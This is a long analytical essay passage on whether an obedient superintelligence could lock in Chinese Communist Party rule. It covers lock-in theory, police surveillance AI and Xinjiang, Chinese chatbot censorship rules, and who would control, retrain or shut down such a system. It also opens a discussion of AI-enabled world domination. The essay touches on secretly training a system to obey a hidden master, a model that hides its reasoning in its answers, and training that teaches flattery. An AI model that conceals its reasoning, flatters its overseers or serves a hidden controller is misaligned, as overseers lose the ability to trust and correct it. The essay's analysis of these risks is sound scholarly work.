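An obedient superintelligence would protect the regime most against rebellion, because loyal AI soldiers would neither join the rebels nor stand aside. To defeat them, the rebels would need nearly equal strength, which the population would not have. The remaining danger is that someone might take power at the top by gaining control of the instructions the systems obey, without having to win over any generals.

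Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion from a longer list of sources of change. He adds the replacement of one generation by the next, governments' limited ability to see and control events, natural disasters, and the desire of many governments to improve society. He thinks technology could greatly reduce all of these but is much less likely to end competition between societies. Governments that can attack each other have to keep changing. Over a long period, competition might favour the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, whatever their founders wanted. If so, the party might keep its name while its aims changed.

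He gives three ways in which competition might end. One power could take a decisive lead, the major powers could agree to divide up territory, or defence could turn out to be much easier than attack. He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that hasn't locked itself in can still do so later, while one that has may never get out. If an open society had a 1 per cent chance each year of locking itself in, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century. This argument holds only if a locked-in society really can't escape, which still needs to be proved.

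### Would such a regime decay?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson denies that immortal AI would lead to permanent rule. He argues that an AI could live forever without keeping the same values or taking over the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive every member, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die of old age, but programmers keep changing it and it gradually becomes harder to use. A world of competing immortals is also easy to imagine. He concludes that the argument for permanent rule requires one power to take over suddenly, through an AI system that improves itself extremely fast, and he doubts that this will happen.

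Some of Hanson's criticism doesn't address the more detailed mechanism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't rely on immortality alone to keep values stable, and their resets and fresh judges are meant to deal with the changes he describes. His doubt about a sudden takeover is a stronger objection to world rule than to permanent rule in China, where the party is already in power.

His argument about decay in *Will World Government Rot?* is more of a threat to the mechanism. He observes that large software systems get worse as programmers adapt them to new users and hardware, because each change ties the parts more closely together and makes the next change more expensive. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but owners almost always end up replacing the system with a new one. He sees a similar pattern in legal codes and older firms, and cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues,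 which found that premodern states became more vulnerable with age. Industries with many competitors keep improving, but those with only a few tend to innovate much less. He leaves open whether a world government would also decay.

If AI programmers could rebuild a large system in a week, a regime could replace its software before it decayed too far. But each rebuild would have to carry the founder's aims into a new system, and could introduce an error. A regime that rebuilt every 20 years would do so 50 times in a thousand years. To have an even chance of keeping the aims intact throughout, it would need the chance of losing them in each rebuild to be at most 1.4 per cent. Over a million years, the limit would be about one in 72,000. The disagreement depends on whether engineers can keep a system's aims separate while they replace everything around them. Nobody has yet had to do this with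 an AI system that governs a country. A regime could avoid the problem by never changing its systems, but only if it had no competitors.

### How confident are the proponents?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider two parts of their argument solid, that an institution's aims could be stored without loss and that an institution could defend a dominant position once it had one. They are less certain about aligning the AI workers and preventing drift. They know of no credible specific objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop developing. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and argue that the possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent. Karnofsky is more tentative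 about lock-in, saying that he is far from confident in his thinking and that this part of his work is underdeveloped.

The 20 per cent figure is the probability that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will bring it about. A one-party state could also outlast every previous government even if it lasted far less than a trillion years. Whether it does depends more on drift over a few centuries and on the party's position among other armed states than on the fate of the galaxy.

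A ruler might also build much of this system without wanting to rule forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that a person would live through many more wars and shifts of power than people do now. A leader who only wanted to survive the next 30 years might therefore build an automated army, constant surveillance and a way of checking that every AI system is loyal. Once these were in place, he might need few extra resources to make the regime last for several more centuries.

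## What does AI-assisted rule in China show so far?

Chinese police have bought facial recognition for more than a decade and have recently started using language models. These tools are far less capable than a superintelligence, but their use is the nearest thing to a test of whether AI helps a one-party state stay in power. Economists have measured the effects of facial recognition, while most claims about newer tools rest on product launches and official plans.

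### Do police buy AI after protests?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of unrest in China with records of government contracts. The unrest records come from a global database of news reports and cover 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The contract records come from the finance ministry and cover almost 3 million contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of these with the 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

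The economists compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), or roughly 18 episodes, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, in the following quarter. Few prefectures saw a rise in unrest that large, since the average was only 2.4 episodes a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to events.

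A local economic boom might cause both protests and police software purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest. Thunderstorms affect whether people gather in the street, but they give the police no direct reason to buy software three months later. If purchases also follow the unrest that weather predicts, the unrest is probably causing them. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day.

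This method gave a larger effect of unrest on purchases, up to 0.38 standard deviations. The figure depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24. Bad weather can also hurt local incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for these hardly changed the result. The study is therefore good evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but its estimate of how many is less precise.

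### Does the technology reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually leads to more protests had less effect in prefectures that already owned more police AI. Comparing prefectures with more and less of it would be misleading, because the police buy most of it where they expect unrest. The table shows how the results differed when a prefecture's earlier purchases were one standard deviation larger.

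| Earlier purchases | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for police | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial recognition for police, together with high-resolution cameras | More than half smaller |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Facial recognition for banks, hospitals and other public bodies | No clear reduction |

The last two rows make it less likely that the findings merely reflect rich or well-run prefectures having fewer protests. But only the weather is random, so police forces that buy a lot of AI may still differ from others in ways nobody measured. The result for facial recognition alone is also statistically weak in the simplest analysis, though clearer with more controls.

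Censorship could also explain the apparent fall in unrest, if prefectures that watched people more closely also kept more protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, and their counts matched those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government. These checks make censorship a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

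Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a regime that needs fewer people to enforce its orders. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They published their data, so others can check the analysis, but the findings come from one team studying one technology in one country.

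### What the firms gained

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of those were for commercial customers. Firms that won contracts from other agencies in prefectures with similar unrest gained less.

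The economists suggest that police data and money help firms build products they can also sell elsewhere, and that better products then strengthen the police. They call this cycle "AI-tocracy". The firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase, since only about 1 per cent of the firms with such contracts had ever exported. In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country.

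The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. Beraja and colleagues describe most of them as small inventions, and the program they used to sort software by customer was right only 72 per cent of the time. They found no sign that the contracts held back other facial-recognition firms, but could not test whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. A state could get very good at recognising faces this way without getting any closer to superintelligence.

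### Xinjiang

China's most intensive use of surveillance technology has been in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From late 2016 the authorities detained huge numbers of them, including up to a million in political education camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. The police chose whom to investigate using a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint records, phone locations, electricity use and information that officials collected on home visits.

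Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used and hired the Berlin security firm Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The app prompted officers to record details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of their car, and to look out for people who avoided their front door or didn't socialise with neighbours. It listed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The platform also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to someone else.

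Human Rights Watch could not log in or connect to the platform's servers. Its findings are strong evidence of what the authorities wanted officers to look for, but they do not show how often the platform flagged people or how many of those people were then detained.

Courts sentenced more people during the wider campaign and punished them more severely. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported 30,595 people sentenced in 2016 and 99,326 in 2017, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022). The share of sentences longer than five years, including life imprisonment and death, rose from 27 per cent to 87 per cent. The government says it was fighting terrorism and that the camps were vocational training centres which respected people's rights.

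Even with the software, officials still visited homes, staffed checkpoints, questioned suspects and guarded prisoners. In a leaked speech from June 2018, the public security minister reportedly said that 1,500 officers from around the country had gone to help Xinjiang's overcrowded prisons and that another 1,000 had followed.

The authorities did not need much accuracy either. Their documents told officials to take everyone who "ought to be taken", and the authorities could tolerate many false alarms because the people affected had no independent court to turn to. The party was also acting against a minority in one region and could call on police from the rest of the country. It would not have those reinforcements if most of China turned against it.

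### Language models in policing and censorship

The system in Xinjiang predates modern language models, which can do things it could not. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that China now has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. He reports that with the latest models, especially those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in, say, a green hoodie. The models can also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs.

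In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and both suggests and carries out decisions. Wuyishan and Yichang were the first two cities chosen for it. The same month, police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that can recognise faces. Human officials still set the goals and approve important decisions, and the robots are allowed to point out suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone.

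Weber also describes a hypothetical response to a protest in which such systems identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport, message their friends to discredit them and make them spend an hour a day with an AI that interrogates and indoctrinates them. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has measured whether language models reduce unrest or the number of police a city needs.

One of the clearer pieces of evidence on censorship is a leaked dataset of about 133,000 texts, which the news site TechCrunch described in March 2025. It was apparently made to help a language model find politically sensitive posts, and included complaints about corrupt local police and rural poverty. Older filters relied heavily on lists of banned words, which people evade with puns and code words, but a language model can recognise a complaint that contains no banned word. The leak did not reveal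 who built the dataset or how well the model worked.

### The rules for Chinese AI services

Chinese law makes AI companies responsible for what their systems produce. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation algorithms could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilisation" have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and update them when the systems change. Measures in force since August 2023 require services that generate text or images for the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. They also ban these services from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

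A technical standard from February 2024 turned this duty into a test. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second limit stops companies from making their chatbots refuse to discuss anything political in order to avoid trouble.

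Separate rules on AI that imitates human conversation and companionship took effect in July 2026. In a draft published the previous December, the regulator proposed that companies assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when someone showed signs of addiction. These checks would protect vulnerable people, but they would also have companies collect information about users' states of mind in a country where the police face few legal limits on obtaining data.

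Audits suggest that the political rules affect models' answers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The exact ratio is uncertain because the center belongs to a rival government and chose which narratives counted as misleading, but the Chinese rules would lead one to expect a difference in this direction.

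These controls are shallower than the obedience the scenario requires. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings is weak evidence that it would protect the party if it could act on its own. Outsiders can also undo some of the censorship training when a company publishes its model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

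### The protests of November 2022

Under its zero-COVID policy, China imposed some of the most extensive digital controls any government has used on a whole population. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a shop or leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

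On October 13, 2022, banners on a bridge in Beijing called for freedom, elections and the removal of Xi Jinping. On November 24, ten people died in a high-rise fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese blamed the Covid lockdown for trapping the victims. Thousands of people then protested in several cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Weber says these were probably the largest protests against the government since 1989. Cameras could identify people in the crowds but had not prevented them from gathering.

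On December 7 the government announced the biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) treats this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until people revolt and then suddenly loosen it. The protests were probably not the only cause of the easing, since the policy was also straining the economy and local governments. The party stayed in power after giving up the policy, and the police later detained some of the protesters.

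A shared grievance is particularly hard to contain through surveillance. Tracking works best when the police know whom to follow, and after three years of lockdowns almost anyone might have joined the protests. Large crowds also gathered without any political demand in 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres overnight to the city of Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks but, Weber writes, were still shocked by their size.

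Smaller protests over seized land, unpaid wages, pollution and corruption also continue, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out. People still get round online censorship, and scandals over food safety or wrongful convictions still cause national outcries. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that the party wants to stop brief outbursts from turning into a lasting memory of resistance, and that it never wanted total censorship, which would have cut Chinese scientists off from the world. If that is right, a protest that disappears from public discussion within months is not much of a failure for the censors.

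### Would better technology remove the errors?

Some of the weaknesses are administrative. Cities and provinces bought systems from different firms, and many of the systems cannot exchange data. Weber reports that this is changing. One programme links Beijing with its neighbours and another links Shanghai with two nearby provinces. Together they cover about 283 million people. But Tibet's data still passes through layers of officials.

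Those officials have reasons to mislead their superiors. Beijing judges them on stability, so they may hide protests, or exaggerate threats to look vigilant. The app in Xinjiang scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which let superiors check on them but also rewarded them for producing reports. Rulers have long struggled to learn the truth from frightened subordinates, and cameras that send footage directly to Beijing would help only with things a camera can see.

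Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and claim that every autocrat who relies on prediction must choose between punishing too many innocent people and missing too many opponents. Because opponents are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. The two conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the error rate. If one person in 10,000 were a real threat and the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, about 90 per cent of those flagged would be real threats. A capable AI could also investigate each alarm at little expense before police acted on it. A regime can stay in power without a perfect system, which may be impossible to build.

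Their other arguments are harder to answer with more computing power. People change their behaviour once they know what the police look for, so a system trained on last year's dissidents may miss this year's. People who are afraid also hide their opinions, which leaves the regime with poor data on what they think. Even a much better system would have to distinguish people who support the party from people who have learned to act as if they do.

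Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect. Surveillance also frightens people who merely think the state might be watching, though Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the fear fades once people see the technology fail.

### The "smart authoritarianism" thesis

In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that China found a way out of what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma. If a regime's control stifles invention, it falls behind its rivals and eventually has to loosen up or lose power. The party kept political control but invested in education, let scientists and students travel, welcomed foreign investors and allowed a large private sector. It also replaced much open violence with selective pressure and subtler censorship,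 such as slowing access to information or burying it under other material. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

Sceptics reply that the economy faces an ageing population, a weak property market and heavy debt, and that invention has not yet raised productivity much. Many firms also compete so fiercely that their profits disappear. Lind answers that similar predictions have been wrong before, including the expectation that anger over COVID controls would endanger the party. She grants that the sceptics may be right about the economy, but thinks other governments should plan for a strong China anyway. That is sensible advice for defence ministries, but it isn't evidence that China's growth will last.

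*AI-tocracy* supports part of the thesis, because it traces commercial software back to police contracts. Beraja and colleagues add that the cycle could break if the state scared off entrepreneurs by seizing their property or detaining them. Lind claims that the party increasingly rules through algorithms rather than force, which is truer of ordinary life in Shanghai than of Xinjiang. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, argues that the system still depends more on millions of informers than on cameras or AI.

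The thesis also describes a party that stayed competitive by giving people some freedom, because its scientists needed foreign colleagues and its firms needed room to experiment. If a superintelligence could do the research, the party might no longer need to allow either, and that need is the most useful protection openness now has in China.

### From cameras to a superintelligence

The evidence from China is most informative about the party's motives. Police buy new tools within months of unrest, and in Xinjiang the authorities used their existing tools against a whole population. The party would very likely use a much stronger tool too.

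The observed limits are a less reliable guide, because many come from people and organisations that a superintelligence could replace. It could make incompatible databases work together, check officials' reports against other evidence, and eventually direct robots to make the visits that informers and police make now. Limits that come from the ruler would remain. Zero-COVID failed because the leadership kept a harsh policy for too long. A perfectly obedient system would carry out a bad policy more efficiently, though it might also warn the leader in time to change course, if he listened.

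China's record is also too short to show that AI could make a regime permanent. Police facial recognition has been spreading since about 2013, and the party has stayed in power. But a regime with a 20 per cent chance of falling each year would still have about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 13 years, so 13 years of survival rules out only very high risks. A regime would need an annual risk of about one in 1,400 to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, and showing a risk that low by the same standard would take about 4,200 years of survival.

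## Could the party keep such a system obedient to a single will?

For a superintelligence to obey the party, someone has to settle whose instructions count as the party's. In China, at least five candidates could claim that authority, and the choice among them matters most when they disagree.

### Who would give the orders?

The single will would most likely be the General Secretary's. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, explained why in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee used to be formal equals who debated policy and occasionally overruled the General Secretary. Xi has moved most decisions into "leading small groups", where nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody dares to argue. Before each meeting he gets a briefing book that lists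 options, and the one he picks becomes policy.

Controlling the system takes more than giving it orders. Somebody must also be able to retrain it, switch it off and check what it is really doing. Xi could not do any of this himself, so other people would hold some of the power whatever the official rules were.

If the system needed the approval of four of the seven Standing Committee members, a deadlock would leave it idle, and any four could turn it on the other three, even if one of them was the General Secretary. If the security services ran it, their chief would know more about his colleagues than they knew about him. Xi has already faced a version of this problem. Shih describes how Xi joined forces with his predecessor, Hu Jintao, to bring down Zhou Yongkang, who had controlled the police and the intelligence service.

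Generals who think an order is reckless can currently stall or report that their units aren't ready. They would lose that option if Xi controlled the weapons directly, but would keep it if they held the launch codes. Engineers at the laboratory could secretly train the system to obey someone else before anyone outside the laboratory had used it. Officials who could not understand its inner workings would have to trust the engineers or hire a second team to check their work, and that team would need checking too.

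### The two problems of dictatorship

Svolik divides the politics of dictatorship into two conflicts. The first is between the rulers and the population, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control. The second is between the dictator and the allies who govern with him, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

The two problems are connected. A dictator who needs soldiers to hold down his people has to give those soldiers money, weapons and influence, which they can use against him. With obedient AI police, a ruler could suppress a revolt without depending on a general, so the first problem would become easier to manage.

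Building such a system could make the dictator's allies much more dangerous to him. They can overthrow him only if other people follow them, and they can foresee losing that power permanently once the AI obeys him alone. Suppose a minister thinks a plot has a 25 per cent chance of success and that failure would ruin him. If he cares only about his own safety, he should join when he expects less than a 25 per cent chance of remaining safe after the system is running. The most dangerous time for the dictator would therefore be the months or years before the handover, when his allies still had something to lose and the means to defend it.

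Frightened officials might not manage to organise a plot. Shih thinks members of the present Politburo trust one another little, probably by design, because friends might combine against Xi. The officials could still delay the project, leave gaps in its data or insist on keeping a switch of their own.

AI could also solve the power-sharing problem by enforcing bargains among party leaders that no court will enforce. Engineers could build a system that refused to arrest any member of the Standing Committee without five votes, whoever gave the order. This would give members a guarantee that no earlier ruling party could offer. But they could rely on it only as far as they trusted that nobody could secretly retrain the system, and a leader who already dominated the committee would have little reason to agree to it. A superintelligence that protected collective rule is possible, but it is more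 likely under a weak General Secretary than a strong one.

### The purges in the high command

The Central Military Commission is the best available evidence on trust at the top. It had seven members when it formed in October 2022.

| Member | Role | Position by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Lost party membership in September 2026 |
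| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Lost party membership in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Later defence minister | Lost party membership in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of joint staff | Lost party membership in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost party membership in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline | Vice-chairman, and a Politburo member since October 2026 |

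The authorities announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on January 24, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. The case then went to military prosecutors. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* notes that observers had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally.

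The damage goes well beyond the army. Mint reports that the party penalised 34 full and alternate members of the Central Committee at its October meeting, including a former Xinjiang party chief and a former technology minister. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that Neil Thomas, an analyst of Chinese politics, put attendance at 74 per cent, the lowest since Mao's time. That figure evidently includes alternates. Among full members, 162 of 205 attended, or 79 per cent, and illness may account for some of the absences.

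The reason for Zhang's fall is less certain. The day after the announcement, the army's newspaper accused both men of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the chairman responsibility system, in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism. This system gives the final say on military affairs to the chairman rather than to a vote of the commission. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, compared these charges with the milder wording used against He Weidong and concluded that Zhang had disagreed with Xi openly. It read later articles in the same newspaper as signs of a dispute over how to develop the army. Differences in propaganda wording are weak evidence for these conclusions, and nobody outside has seen the case files. Corruption and disloyalty may also overlap, because a general who sells promotions gains a following.

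Many scholars have assumed that the party lets the army run its own affairs in return for political loyalty. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, writes that Xi claimed the right to make every military decision but in practice continued to respect many of the army's interests. Xi's removal of the army's most senior professional soldier suggests that this bargain has weakened. Shih adds that early in his career Xi spent years cultivating officers in Fujian province and built them a dormitory, and that he later promoted some of them but has since purged several.

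A leader who can't trust generals he has known for decades has a strong motive to replace them with machines that can't form cliques, but he also has fewer people he can trust to install the machines. But Xi removed China's top general without visible resistance from the troops. If the elite's threat to remove him is already this weak, an obedient AI would mainly preserve the existing concentration of power, and the dangerous period before the handover might pass without a serious challenge to him.

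### Would the ruler learn the truth?

The more a dictator's subordinates fear him, the less he can believe what they tell him. A superintelligence that reported honestly would be valuable to him for this reason alone. It would have no career to protect, and it could compare a governor's growth figures with electricity use, satellite images and tax receipts.

*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues instead that machine learning would make an autocrat more confident but no better informed. Democratic governments learn from elections and a free press when they are wrong, and autocrats who lack these may turn to machine learning as a substitute. But the data come from a society that the regime has already frightened and censored. A program trained on them would repeat the regime's assumptions, officials would act on its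 output, and their actions would produce more data of the same kind.

This was a strong argument about the software of 2022, which mostly found patterns in whatever data its makers supplied. It is weaker against a superintelligence that could notice that its data were biased and look for evidence elsewhere. It is harder to know whether such a system would tell the leader what it found. An audit of DeepSeek's model found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was omitted or reworded in its final answer. So far, political training seems to affect what such a model reports more than what it has learned.

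The party could try to keep two versions, an orthodox one for the public and a candid one for China's leaders. The candid version would be very dangerous to the party, because anyone who used it could learn which policies had failed and which officials had lied. The leader would also have to accept its unwelcome reports. If he marked them down, as rulers tend to do with their advisers' reports, the training would gradually teach it to flatter him.

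Accurate information does not guarantee better decisions either. Shih doubts that ignorance explains China's main policy errors. Scholars who have lectured to the Politburo told him that the question sessions are unscripted, and experts reach the leadership through many channels. Shih and his co-authors found that officials knew foreign mRNA vaccines against Covid worked better but sold only domestic ones, partly to support Chinese drug companies. An honest AI could help when interest groups send rival experts and Xi has to guess between them, as sometimes happens. It would help much less when the party understood the cost of a policy and chose it anyway to protect its power.

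An honest system would also give the leader information about his colleagues. If bribery is as common as the party's anti-corruption campaign implies, that information could be grounds for arresting almost any official. Officials who have avoided arrest because nobody has looked closely would have one more reason to prevent the system from being built or to deny it access to their financial accounts.

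### What would it obey after he dies?

Xi is 73, and Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) calls a fourth term almost certain, which would end in 2032, when he will be 79. Shih says there is no succession plan. He argues that naming an heir worked badly under Stalin and Mao because the heir becomes a target, and that today's leaders lack the long shared history that helped the revolution's veterans settle matters after Mao died in 1976.

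Shih expects even a short gap in command to be dangerous. Bureaucrats now block large transfers of money abroad because they fear that someone in Beijing will notice. If they thought nobody would be watching for a week or two, some would take bribes to approve the transfers, and China's foreign reserves, which he puts at less than 5 per cent of its money supply, could run out. An AI that kept enforcing the rules would prevent this kind of collapse. But its designers would still have to decide who could give it new orders, and that choice would determine what became permanent.

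If the system obeyed **an office**, it would follow whoever was General Secretary. This would fix the party's structure but not its policies, since a reformer like Gorbachev could take office and command the same system. The system would also have to judge whether an appointment was valid. In 1957 most of the Soviet party's inner leadership voted to remove Khrushchev, who appealed to the larger Central Committee and won. A system that accepted the first vote as valid would have stopped obeying him, so whoever wrote its rules would in effect be choosing future leaders.

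Obedience to a named person is simpler, and it suits a leader who trusts nobody. It would keep him in power for life. If he became senile, no colleague could overrule him unless the system had instructions for deciding when he was no longer fit, and those instructions would give rivals an obvious way to depose him. When he died, the system would have no one to obey, and the first group to gain access could seize total power.

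The party could bind the system to written doctrine, which would outlive any leader. Its October 2026 communiqué announced a new body of doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building", People's Daily reports. The Chinese version, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), published by the army's news site 中国军网, treats the party constitution as fundamental. It also tells members to follow Marxism-Leninism, Mao Zedong Thought, Deng Xiaoping Theory and three later doctrines, and calls for both collective decision-making and centralised leadership. Parts of this doctrine conflict. Mao launched mass campaigns against the party's own officials, for example, while Deng wanted stability and markets. People can live with the contradictions because whoever is in charge decides which doctrine matters. A machine bound by these texts would also need someone to interpret them, and it would then be obeying the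 interpreter.

Finally, the system could obey **a dead leader's recorded wishes**, which would allow the least change. China tried something similar in February 1977, when supporters of Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, pledged to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided and follow whatever instructions he had given. Deng and his allies defeated this "two whatevers" position the next year and began the economic reforms. A superintelligence enforcing Mao's wishes would have prevented this, and China might still have collective farms.

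A leader who wanted the system to keep obeying him after his death would have to stop his successors from altering it, because almost any of them would want to. Nobody could then retrain it, even to correct a mistake. Locking it against changes during his lifetime would prevent him from fixing it himself, so he might wait until he was dying, but he would then need help from engineers and colleagues who would soon be free of him. The scenario therefore needs a few people to give up unprecedented power for a dead man's sake. Some might do so out of faith, or because they feared one another more than they wanted that power.

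Of the four, loyalty to a named person best fits Xi's record of gathering power and putting off naming an heir. It also gives the least protection against a struggle when he dies. A regime can survive such a struggle, as the CCP did in 1976, but each one could change the party's direction.

### Would the party build it at all?

This scenario may never arise, because the party might refuse to build a machine stronger than itself, or might build one and never let it command anything. Shih's account of the party's priorities supports this objection. He says the leadership cares about preserving its power even more than about surviving, and will accept slower growth or worse public health to keep control of banks and scientists. It fears that someone abroad, or even inside the party, will use AI to take power away from it.

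Solving alignment would not remove this fear, since a perfectly obedient machine is exactly what a usurper would want.

Shih's own position is more moderate than the objection. He expects the party to spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek obtain chips, but also to put people in government agencies and companies who can stop a system when necessary. He is almost sure that DeepSeek's headquarters already has someone who can "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

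Official policy in 2025 and 2026 fits his version better than the stronger one. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member Shih considers responsible for AI, argued that China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were. In April, Xi told the Politburo that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. But in August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers public administration and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In October, the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 economic plan called for AI across the economy and stronger rules for it.

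China's AI policy emphasizes spreading useful AI widely. The Ideas Letter contrasts this with the American fixation on AGI, and notes that even the word for "general" in the Chinese term for AGI suggests wide use. China has also discouraged firms from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, which puts independence from foreign suppliers ahead of speed. Neither policy amounts to a refusal to build superintelligence, since a government that doesn't expect one soon would behave in much the same way.

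The internet is a useful precedent. The party recognised early that the internet threatened its control over information and independent organising, but it still let people go online, and it developed the censorship system alongside the network. It ended up with a better view of society than it had before.

Shutdown mechanisms are harder to design for a system that runs a country. If 1,000 people could each halt it, and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one stoppage every year. Giving only five people that power would cut the chance to about 0.5 per cent, but a plotter would then know which five people he needed to win over.

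The evidence is fairly strong that the party will build powerful AI if it can, and weaker that it will give AI full control of the army and police. Competition could push it to do so. If American forces began to act faster than a human officer could approve each decision, keeping officers in a position to stop the party's own systems would become a military weakness. The party would then have to decide whether it feared military defeat more than losing control of its forces.

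## Would the regime's control stop at its borders?

A superintelligence that kept the party in power at home would not necessarily let it rule anyone else. Ruling the world permanently would require an enormous lead over every other country, including the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons and, at the end of 2026, better AI.

### From a lead in AI to world rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a lead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from dominating the world. The argument that AI could produce one has four steps:

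1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly, so the leading country pulls away.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop far better weapons, hacking tools and factories.
4. These defeat every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of this argument in Situational Awareness. He expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligences could disable an enemy's forces by hacking before their owner had deployed them widely. He concedes that nobody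 knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow this down.

Most of the evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from the companies that build AI. Amodei reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and already speeds up the company's work substantially. He thinks the current generation of AI may be only a year or two from building the next by itself.

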